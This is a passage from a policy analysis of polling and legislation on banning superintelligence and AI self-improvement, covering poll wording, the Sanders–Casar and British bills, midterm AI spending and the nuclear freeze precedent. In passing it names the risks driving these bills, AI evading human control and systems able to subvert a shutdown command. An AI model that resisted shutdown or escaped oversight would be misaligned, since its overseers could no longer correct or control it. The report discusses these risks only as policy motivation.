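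| YouGov for ControlAI | January 2025, 2,344 British adults | Outlaw smarter-than-human AI | None | 60% support |
| YouGov for ControlAI | As above | Prohibit AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful | None | 63% support |
| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute | 29 September to 5 October 2025, 2,000 US adults | How superhuman AI should be developed | A range from never to "as quickly as possible" | 30% never, about 34% only once proven safe |
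| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute | As above | "Immediate pause until safety is proven" | None (each approach rated separately) | 64% support |
| Fox News, via Balara | Published 18 December 2025, US registered voters | Careful development to manage risks | Rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 US likely voters | No AI "smarter than humans until they can demonstrate they can control them" | None | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
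| AI Policy Institute | As above | AI "more powerful than those currently in existence" made illegal "for the time being" | No regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | As above | The same ban | Mandatory "safety measures and security standards" | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Data for Progress, via Common Dreams | September 2026, over 1,300 US likely voters | Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | Not reported | 68% support, 25% oppose |
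| Quinnipiac University Poll and El Balad | Published 30 September 2026, US adults | What US companies should do about the pace of AI | Stop, slow down, keep the pace, speed up | 30%, 47%, 14%, 5% |
| Bryson Gillette, via Mousicos | Late September 2026, 1,000 US registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | Not reported | 58% oppose |
| AP-NORC, via Los Angeles Times | Published 8 October 2026, US adults | Pace of AI development | Too fast, about right, too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |

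### How a ban can lose to standards and still beat no regulation

A voter who ranks standards first, a ban second and no regulation last will choose standards over a ban, and a ban over no regulation. These choices are consistent because the two questions offer different alternatives to a ban.

Some arithmetic shows how common this ranking must be. Leaving out everyone who answered "not sure", standards beat the ban by 76 to 24, the ban beats no regulation by 79 to 21, and standards beat no regulation by 91 to 9. The following 100 imaginary voters would produce exactly those results:

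| Ranking, from best to worst | Voters |
|---|---|
| Standards, ban, no regulation | 55 |
| Ban, standards, no regulation | 24 |
| Standards, no regulation, ban | 12 |
| No regulation, standards, ban | 9 |

Other splits would also fit, but all of them put at least 55 voters in the top row. If 76 out of 100 voters prefer standards to a ban and 79 prefer a ban to no regulation, at least 55 must hold both preferences.

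This estimate assumes that the undecided voters were the same people in each question, which is only roughly true. Including them lowers the guaranteed overlap to 29% of all voters. Both figures also assume that the institute asked the same people all three questions. It probably did, because it notes a smaller sample wherever it asked only some respondents, and these questions have no such note.

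These results are harder to reconcile with the 82% who agreed that smarter-than-human AI should wait until companies can control it. At least 48% of voters must have agreed with that statement and also chosen standards over a ban. They seem to have rejected a prohibition that they supported in another question.

However, the two questions covered different systems. The ban would have stopped companies from building anything more powerful than today's AI, even a modestly upgraded chatbot. The 82% statement was only about AI smarter than humans. A voter can support ordinary upgrades under safety rules and still want companies to stop short of superhuman systems. The 66% to 21% result is therefore good evidence that voters don't want to freeze AI at its present level, but much weaker evidence about a ban on superintelligence alone.

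The statement also resembles a safety standard, because it would let a company go ahead if it demonstrates control. The format probably raised agreement too, since people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when no downside is mentioned. The "off switch" question used the same format and got 86% agreement.

### The data-centre example

The AI Policy Institute also asked about new data centres in the respondent's community. Given a choice between banning them and allowing them with no AI-specific regulation, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the institute then offered the same ban, in the same words, against data centres whose AI systems would be subject to guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data centres.

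At least a third of the ban's original supporters abandoned it once there was a regulated option, although the ban itself hadn't changed. They may have first chosen the ban because it was the only way to reject unregulated data centres. The rest, at most two-thirds, preferred no data centre even to a regulated one.

Support for the AI ban fell much further when standards became available, from 63% to 21%. One explanation is that a ban keeps more of its support when the proposed standards don't address people's reasons for wanting it. Someone who wants to ban powerful AI because it might escape human control was offered rules to prevent that. Someone who objects to a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills was offered transparency rules and retraining for workers, which would help with neither. The institute didn't ask voters for their reasons, so this is a guess.

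The regulated option's nine-point lead is also only slightly larger than its margin of error, which is about eight points. Republicans favoured regulated data centres by 54% to 29%, while Democrats were evenly split, with 44% for each option.

The AI Policy Institute's publicity overstates how widely voters accept regulated data centres. Its *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) claims that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept one in their area. Those figures come from a question in which the only other choice was an unregulated data centre, so people who wanted neither had to pick one or say they weren't sure. When a ban was an option, acceptance fell to 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

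### Was the choice between a ban and standards fair?

The AI Policy Institute's wording increased support for the ban in one respect, by making it temporary. A permanent ban would probably have received less support, judging by the 30% who chose "never" for superhuman AI in the Future of Life Institute's survey.

In other respects, the wording favoured standards. The institute described them by the harms they would prevent, including the use of AI to make bioweapons and AI "evading human control", but named no harms when describing the ban. A voter could reasonably have assumed that the standards would work. Yet nobody knows how to guarantee that AI won't evade human control, and the AI Policy Institute itself calls control of AI an unsolved problem in its summary of the case for regulation. For a more even comparison, the institute could have described what the standards would require companies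 to do, such as pass certain tests before release, and mentioned that the tests might miss something.

The institute's report describes its central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the published wording of these three forced choices includes no argument against either option. Other questions in the poll did include counterarguments. After reading that critics feared slower innovation and too much government control, voters still supported mandatory pre-release safety tests by 71% to 13%. Support for standards therefore held despite some criticism, but these voters saw no argument for or against the ban.

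The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before choosing between a ban and standards, respondents had answered several questions about government safety reviews and had read that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI. Two questions earlier, they had also chosen between standards and no regulation. People like to be consistent, so those who picked standards then had a reason to pick them again.

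The sponsors all have positions, and their polls tend to support those positions. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI campaign against superintelligence, and neither made people choose between a ban and safety standards. The AI Policy Institute offered that choice and concluded that voters want standards. Its January release, *New Polling* (2026), includes a call for AI legislation from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network. The sponsors' positions don't make the answers false, but sponsors decide which alternatives people see, and in these polls the alternatives offered can change support for a ban by 40 points.

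In 2023 the institute paid YouGov to repeat a set of its questions, and the results were close. This is reassuring about the online panel from which the institute recruits respondents, but the comparison can't reveal bias in the wording, which was identical in both surveys.

Quinnipiac is a better check because it is a university pollster with no AI policy to promote. It found 30% support for stopping, somewhat higher than the AI Policy Institute's 21% for a ban but still far below the majorities in single-proposal polls. The options weren't quite the same, since "slow down" describes a pace rather than a rule, and people often choose the moderate option on a scale. In a separate question, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The AI Policy Institute is therefore not the only pollster to find majority support for standards and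 minority support for a halt.

### Arguments about China and medicine

Opponents of a ban would probably argue that it would let China overtake the United States and make patients wait longer for cures. The best way to measure the effect of these arguments would be to ask everyone about the same ban but show the arguments only to a random half. None of the results below comes from such an experiment, but they give some indication of what one might find.

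Americans seem to want both safety and a lead over China. El Balad reports that in the Quinnipiac poll, 81% thought safety should take priority over staying ahead in the race to innovate, and 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. At least half of respondents must have held both views. They may have to choose between the two under a ban that binds only American companies, but not under a slower pace or a set of standards.

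In a Fox News poll, only two in ten voters chose rapid AI development over a more cautious approach, even though the poll described speed as a way to stay ahead of countries like China. According to *Instead of Listening to Americans*, by the campaign group Demand Progress, Gallup found that 80% of Americans want the government to prioritise AI safety even if development slows. But careful development is easy to support, and neither pollster asked whether people would accept a halt while China carried on.

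The AI Policy Institute came closer when it asked about the United States working with other countries on shared safety standards. Voters read that opponents feared constraints on American companies while "adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Support was 55%, with 26% opposed, the lowest support for any policy the institute tested with a support-or-oppose question. The argument about China may be the reason, though some voters may simply dislike international agreements.

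Another result from the same poll looks more worrying for supporters of a ban. Asked about their priorities for AI policy, 71% chose keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Opponents could seriously damage support for a ban by persuading those voters that it would give up the advantage. Campaigners might point out that the Sanders–Casar proposal seeks international agreements against superintelligence, but answers to the shared-standards question suggest that international cooperation is harder to win support for.

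The medical argument against a ban could be even stronger. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 60% for competing with other countries. Curing diseases also persuaded far more people than any of the risks of such AI did. But only 58% considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, a smaller share than for any risk on the list. The medical argument would therefore be more effective against a ban that stops expert-level AI than against one limited to superintelligence.

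The people who supported restriction in that survey had heard at least an outline of both sides. Before rating the benefits and risks of superhuman AI, they read that its proponents expect "enormous benefits" and its critics warn of "extreme risks". A well-funded advertising campaign about cancer patients would be a much harder test of their support.

People can support regulation even after hearing a fuller case against it. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still supported all five proposals for regulating AI domestically, as well as an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. The treaty is a ban, but the two arguments that a ban on AI development would face, that other countries would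 continue and that medical benefits would be lost, don't apply to it. It would cover other countries too, and few people expect medical benefits from autonomous weapons.

### Questions about self-improvement itself

Nearly all of these polls are about superintelligence, powerful AI in general or the pace of development. In the table, only YouGov's British survey covered a ban on AI self-improvement. It found that 63% supported prohibiting AI systems that can make themselves smarter or more powerful, while 60% supported outlawing smarter-than-human AI. The small difference suggests that British adults reacted to the two ideas similarly, at least when offered no alternative.

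In a Bryson Gillette survey, 64% of respondents considered superhuman AI "improving beyond human intervention" a good reason not to develop it, almost as many as the 66% who said the same of possible human extinction. But respondents could agree with that reason without supporting a law, and Bryson Gillette did not ask about a law banning only self-improvement.

Polls on banning superintelligence don't measure support for banning self-improvement, because the two bans would prohibit different things. Someone who fears a machine that outsmarts everybody, but doesn't mind Claude running experiments for Anthropic's researchers, would support a ban on superintelligence and oppose a broad ban on self-improvement, which would stop those experiments. Someone who is comfortable with very capable AI provided that people build it would do the opposite.

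Polls on a general pause are also a poor substitute for polls on a self-improvement ban. A pause stops human researchers as well as AI systems, while a ban on self-improvement would let the researchers continue, which could make it more popular. It could also be less popular once voters learned that it might take coding assistants away from engineers, a drawback that pollsters did not mention to the people who supported a pause.

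The Future of Life Institute's survey makes opinions on self-improvement especially hard to separate from opinions on superhuman AI. Its description of superhuman AI listed "improving their own capabilities and designing even better AI systems" among the abilities of such systems. The 64% who said that developers should wait or never build superhuman AI were therefore judging self-improvement along with scientific discovery and strategic planning, and some may hardly have noticed that self-improvement was on the list.

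A useful poll would offer three options: forbidding AI systems from designing their successors, allowing it when people approve and supervise each step, and leaving the decision to the companies. The second option would probably do well, since it resembles the standards that voters prefer elsewhere. It is also very close to the Beijing rule, which makes an exception for human approval. A pollster could accurately call that rule either a ban or a safety standard, and earlier results suggest that the choice of label could greatly affect the answer.

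## Does public support turn into political support?

Public support has so far turned into political support for stricter AI regulation, but hardly at all for a ban. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, dozens of candidates won after campaigning against technology companies. The main accounts of those elections don't describe anyone winning on a promise to ban superintelligence, and the bill that would ban it did not leave committee that autumn. A similar British bill has very little chance of becoming law.

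### What lies between a poll majority and a vote

Legislatures fail to pass many popular policies. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with the law on 39 policies across the American states. The law matched majority opinion only about half the time, though more often on issues that attracted a lot of attention.

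Attention matters because a politician who ignores a majority loses votes only if people in that majority choose a candidate based on the issue. The parties also have to take different sides, so that these voters have someone else to vote for. Even then, a smaller group of opponents can win if it is better organised, and whoever controls the legislature's timetable can keep a bill from reaching a vote.

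Gun control shows how a popular measure can fail. In April 2013, a few months after the Sandy Hook school shooting, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. The Senate voted 54 to 46 for a compromise that would have extended checks to gun shows and internet sales, but the measure needed 60 votes and failed. Few Americans opposed it, but those who did had a powerful lobby, and senators expected them to remember the vote.

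### How much do voters care about AI?

There is little good evidence on how AI ranks against other issues. Just before the midterms, HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reported that polls showed broad wariness of AI, but that voters did not yet rank it high among the issues that decide their votes. It gave no figures for this. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. That result measures opinions of AI, and voters who think badly of it can still choose a candidate because of another issue, such as food prices.

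Local votes on data centres are somewhat better evidence, because they had consequences. Restrictions won in most places, although the published counts differ. NDTV Profit reported that 43 cities voted to restrict construction. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reported that about 33 restrictive measures passed, out of roughly 45 measures on the ballot. Senator Bernie Sanders later told the Senate that 46 of 47 communities had voted for a moratorium or limits, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*.

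It is much less clear whether these people were voting about AI itself. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who founded the organisation Evitable, thinks they were. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), he argues that voters want a pause on AI and that the way to get one is to target the chips. Landes attributes the local votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. The ballots can't settle the matter, because residents who feared extinction would have voted the same way as those who feared higher bills.

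Landes's explanation needs fewer assumptions. The share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects rose from 41% to 53% in a year, according to a poll in the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. This rise did not depend on concern about superintelligence. A politician who wanted to satisfy these voters could start with the siting and electricity costs of data centres, without taking a position on self-improving AI.

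### The coalition for a ban

People who agree on little else signed the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists among the signatories the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Five Nobel laureates also signed, as did Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and one of Donald Trump's earliest supporters.

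The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act came from a narrower group. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, are both on the left. Sanders argues that the companies have admitted they don't fully understand or control their technology, so letting them make it more powerful is irresponsible. His office also presents the bill as a way to enforce promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind.

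Casar puts more weight on self-improvement. He told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the release accompanying the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he said the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".

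Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. He was speaking for himself, and the endorsements don't show what most staff at either company think. But they make it harder for opponents to claim that only people who don't understand the technology want a ban.

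The bill has not yet attracted the same coalition as the statement. Bannon attended the same AI conference as Sanders in September, but the Los Angeles Times report names no Republican supporter of the bill. One likely reason is that the statement left open who would enforce the prohibition, while the bill creates a new cabinet department to do it. A conservative who distrusts federal agencies could sign the statement and oppose the bill. If so, keeping a ban brief helps to build a coalition, and drafting it into law then splits that coalition. But the sponsors' politics may have put conservatives off the bill before they read it.

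### Those who want something milder

Some of the bill's critics share its sponsors' fears. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary" (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, also wanted an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

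The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for tools to pace automated AI development and did not ask for a ban. It addresses self-improvement more directly than most other proposals, because automated AI development is what a ban on self-improvement would stop. But a government needs tools to pace this development only if it expects some of it to continue.

The heads of the two leading companies both proposed graduated limits at the end of November. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself and drew immediate criticism from the industry. Amodei also said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed "evolving limits" that would require companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before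 passing each capability threshold.

Politicians who want to act on AI risk can now choose a policy that the companies say they would accept, and most voters prefer safety standards to a ban. That is a problem for campaigners who want a ban. They can answer that the companies would have great influence over where the thresholds are set, but that argument is harder to make in one sentence.

### Those who oppose a ban

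The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that has argued against this kind of rule for years, opposed the bill. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), its analysts Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argued that most innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should generally allow them and add guardrails where they prove necessary. Supporters of a ban reject that premise, arguing that the harm from losing control of a superintelligence would be neither modest nor reversible.

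President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". He was using the word for AI in general, so he may not have meant to endorse machines that outsmart humanity. But he is clearly hostile to limits, and his reason is competition. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, adding that the United States was well ahead of China.

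Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, object to one country mandating a pause without an international agreement. Sanders compared the problem to nuclear arms control and pointed out that Ronald Reagan, a staunch conservative, negotiated a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. But the bill's domestic prohibition would apply even without an international agreement.

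### What candidates ran on in 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, helped by opposition to the technology industry. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with shaping key races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used unease about data centres to defeat Republicans. Manny Rutinel won a House seat in Colorado after making his work on state AI laws central to his campaign. Annie Andrews won a Senate seat in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points, on a platform that included phone-free schools and protecting children online.

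None of these varied complaints about technology amounts to a demand for a ban on superintelligence. Jon Ossoff, who won easily in Georgia, came closer in his victory speech by attacking "tech titans" who build bunkers and warn that their own AI could cause human extinction. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a ban outright, but she did so the day after the election, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

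Even the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the superintelligence statement, did not claim a mandate for prohibition. Its post-election *Statement* (Kleinman, 2026) celebrated the success of candidates "who ran on regulating AI" and said that voters wanted "strong and effective guardrails". Casar had said in September that the ban should be a top priority if Democrats won. After they won, he spoke more broadly of defending people's "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", a goal that could justify many different bills.

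The election weakened the "beat China" argument against a ban. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, told Miller and colleagues that her party's message "did not resonate at all" in places where it needed to, although polls had suggested it might be effective. Republicans lost for many reasons, so the election is a rougher test of the message than a survey experiment, but candidates who want to restrict AI now have less reason to fear that attack.

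### What the AI industry's money bought

Two networks of political committees with money from AI companies' executives and investors fought over regulation in 2026. NDTV Profit gives the figures below.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light-touch federal regulation |
| Prominent donors | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman of OpenAI |
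| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| Primary campaign of Alex Bores in New York | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future has a higher success rate partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its clearest victory came in June, when Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. That victory cost the group further donations from two major donors. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after an outcry from OpenAI's employees, and Ron Conway said he would not give again.

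Both networks then pulled back. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and by late October only 5% of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's calculations from federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). South Carolina was one exception. Two committees supporting the industry spent $4.8 million there backing the losing Republican, Darline Graham, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

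White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Her spending total is weak evidence about AI, because more than $64 million of it was cryptocurrency money spent against Brown in Ohio.

Pro-AI spending did not reliably buy candidates' agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida. He came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI spending.

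But this spending did not test political support for a ban. According to UA.News, a central dispute between the committees is whether a single federal system should override state AI laws. Both networks promote AI development, including the one that wants stricter rules. A serious attempt to pass a ban might therefore unite donors who spent 2026 fighting each other, and campaigners for a ban have no committee of comparable size.

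### Who decides whether Congress votes

The ban became S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Landes reported after the election that both bills were in committee and mentioned no hearing on either. This is weak evidence about their merits, because Sanders and Casar unveiled the text on 23 September, less than six weeks before the election, in a Congress that Republicans controlled. Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends, and Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported in December that Sanders plans to reintroduce his in the session that starts in January 2027.

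Democratic control removes one obstacle, since Democrats will chair the committees and set the timetable. But most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which requires Republican support, and Trump could veto whatever passed. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Progressives already seem to be looking beyond his presidency. They want potential Democratic presidential candidates to treat the ban as a priority, according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026).

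Graduated limits have also failed to get a vote, even with sponsors from both parties. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers of advanced AI submit to federal evaluation. It forbade much less than the Sanders–Casar bill, but the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no action after its referral to committee on the day it was introduced. A year later, ten House members from both parties were still urging their leaders to fast-track AI oversight bills, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* noted.

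### The British bill

In Britain the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, so public support has little effect unless ministers or their backbenchers respond to it. ControlAI has lobbied individual parliamentarians, and by December 2025 it counted more than 100 of the 1,400-plus members of the two houses as supporters. They signed a statement calling superintelligent AI a threat to national and global security. It asked for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, so the signatures don't show that more than 100 members would vote for a ban.

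In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. He told the Commons that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control and argued that a country cannot be truly sovereign with "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The appeal to sovereignty suited a Parliament in which many members care more about national control than about technology.

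His bill is a private member's bill, which means a backbencher proposed it, not the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support. The Commons normally sets aside only 13 Fridays a session for them, and a single MP can block an undebated bill by shouting "object".

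Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but it had not yet introduced a bill to do so when Sobel spoke. Around that time, the government did publish a toolkit to help businesses manage AI risks.

Private members' bills occasionally make major changes. Parliament abolished hanging for murder through one in 1965, when most of the public wanted to keep it. The Labour government gave that bill the parliamentary time it needed. ControlAI has the public's support, but the government has not given it parliamentary time.

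### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is the closest historical test of whether a simple, popular demand can become policy. In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a short *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons" and of the missiles and aircraft designed to deliver them.

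The main alternative at the time was a graduated scheme, the SALT II treaty of 1979. It capped each side at 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, with a lower limit of 1,320 on those carrying multiple warheads or cruise missiles. Few voters could have explained it, and the Senate never ratified it. Forsberg wanted a proposal that ordinary people could understand and organise around.

In November 1980, voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts approved a nuclear weapons freeze. It won in most of the towns there that backed Ronald Reagan for president on the same day. By the spring of 1982, 72% of Americans supported the freeze in a New York Times and CBS News poll, though support fell sharply if it would leave the Soviet Union ahead. In June about a million people demonstrated in New York. Wisconsin voters approved a freeze in September, and in November eight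 of the nine states that voted on it did the same, while Arizona rejected it.

Congress was slower to support a nuclear freeze. Edward Markey introduced a freeze resolution in the House in 1982, but that August the House chose a weaker alternative by 204 to 202. After the elections, it debated a freeze resolution for weeks and amended it many times before passing it by 278 to 149 in May 1983. One amendment would have ended the freeze unless arms reductions followed within a set period. The amendments let members who disliked the freeze vote for it and tell their constituents that they had supported it.

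The resolution only set an aim for negotiations, so it would not have frozen anything by itself. Less than three weeks later the House voted to fund the MX, a new missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected a freeze in October by 58 to 40. In 1984 the Democratic presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, endorsed the freeze and lost 49 states to Reagan, its most prominent opponent.

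The nuclear freeze campaign failed on its own terms, since neither the United States nor the Soviet Union adopted the freeze. The United States built new nuclear weapons throughout the 1980s. Millions of people who supported the freeze must also have voted for Reagan, which suggests that few of these voters cared more about the freeze than about the economy. David Meyer argues in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that sympathetic politicians took up the campaign's language while weakening its demand, and that the campaign lost energy as it was absorbed into ordinary politics.

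The case that the nuclear freeze campaign changed policy rests on Reagan's shift toward arms control. He came to office hostile to it, but in May 1982, as the campaign approached its peak, he proposed talks on reducing long-range missiles, and by 1984 he was speaking of a world without nuclear weapons. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), credits popular protest in America and Europe with much of this shift. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a class of missiles, which went further than a freeze.

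Reagan's admirers credit his military build-up with bringing the Soviets to the table, and Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 surely mattered more than any American referendum. But Reagan made his first proposals before Gorbachev took power, when the build-up had barely begun, and that timing is hard to explain without domestic pressure.

The campaign also made some weapons harder to fund. In 1985 Congress limited the MX to 50 missiles, half of what Reagan wanted, and barred tests of anti-satellite weapons against objects in space. Because the government was buying the weapons, Congress could do this by withholding money in bills that had to pass every year. Supporters of an AI ban can't rely on the same method, because private companies pay for most AI development.

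## Can a simple ban be written into law and stay simple?

The ban itself can stay simple. The American and British bills of September 2026 each forbid superintelligence in about a sentence. The rest of the law gets much longer, because someone has to define the forbidden system, measure it and decide what to do about systems that come close. The American bill also includes a computing threshold and a licensing scheme, both run by a new government department.

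### Capabilities, activities and inputs

A law can ban a capability, an activity or an input. A capability ban covers systems that can do certain things, however they were built. An activity ban covers a way of working, such as using AI to develop AI. An input ban covers something developers need, such as computing power.

A capability ban comes closest to targeting what people fear. It would cover a superintelligence built by human researchers, but not a weak system that trains a slightly better one, even if nobody supervised the training. Someone would also have to test each system, and AI abilities are too uneven for any single test to settle whether the ban applies. The paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that an excellent score on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't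 justify assumptions about others. A company could therefore cite its system's failures to contest a prosecution based on high scores.

An activity ban can apply to self-improvement before anything dangerous exists, but it doesn't cover a superintelligence that people build without AI's help. Evidence of a violation is inside the company, in work logs and internal messages, so a regulator must either rely on the company's own reports or have an inspector with access to nearly everything. Even Anthropic, with full access to its own records, relied on Claude models to rate how much of the research Claude leads.

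Inputs are much easier to measure. The American bill sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, the single arithmetical steps in training a model. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 10,000 chips reach the threshold in about 29 days. At a rental price of two dollars per chip per hour, the run would cost roughly $14 million. An outsider who knows how many chips a company has and how long they ran can check the company's figure.

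A limit on computing doesn't account for better methods. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, 10^25 operations would achieve what had previously taken eight times as many. AI systems that do research could shorten the halving time, so a fixed limit would weaken fastest in the situation that worries campaigners most.

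Sanders's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), targeted an even more visible input. Introduced in March 2026, it would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Any local official can recognise a building site, but the moratorium would leave companies free to run self-improving systems in the data centres they already have.

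### What the American bill contains

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a permanent capability ban with a temporary limit on an input. The ban would stop anyone from building or deploying superintelligence, defined as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

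A company that violated the ban would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as forced dissolution, in which a company loses its charter and permanently stops doing business. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. These penalties would also apply to attempts to get around the ban or the pause.

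The pause would begin immediately and cover the development of systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. That isn't a high threshold by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice as many to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. According to Stan, the pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

"Fully staffed" is an odd condition for ending a pause, because few government departments ever fill every post. But it helps the sponsors, because a president who disliked the law could normally undermine it by leaving the regulator unstaffed, and here that would keep the pause in force. AI companies would then have a strong interest in getting the department staffed.

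Once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that it would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment. The plan requirement matters more for self-improvement than the approval requirement, because a company can use a model to build the next one without releasing it.

So most of the bill is a graduated limit. The flat ban covers only systems that qualify as superintelligence, and less capable systems above the 10^25 threshold need a licence. The department would monitor these systems for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command, and supervise the removal of any it found. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which implies that the sponsors expect somebody to break the ban.

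### Two descriptions of the same definition

The sponsors described superintelligence differently in the two documents they published in September. The first was a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the second was the bill's accompanying release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted.

| | 3 September summary | 23 September release |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | "match or exceed" human performance | "exceeds" human performance |
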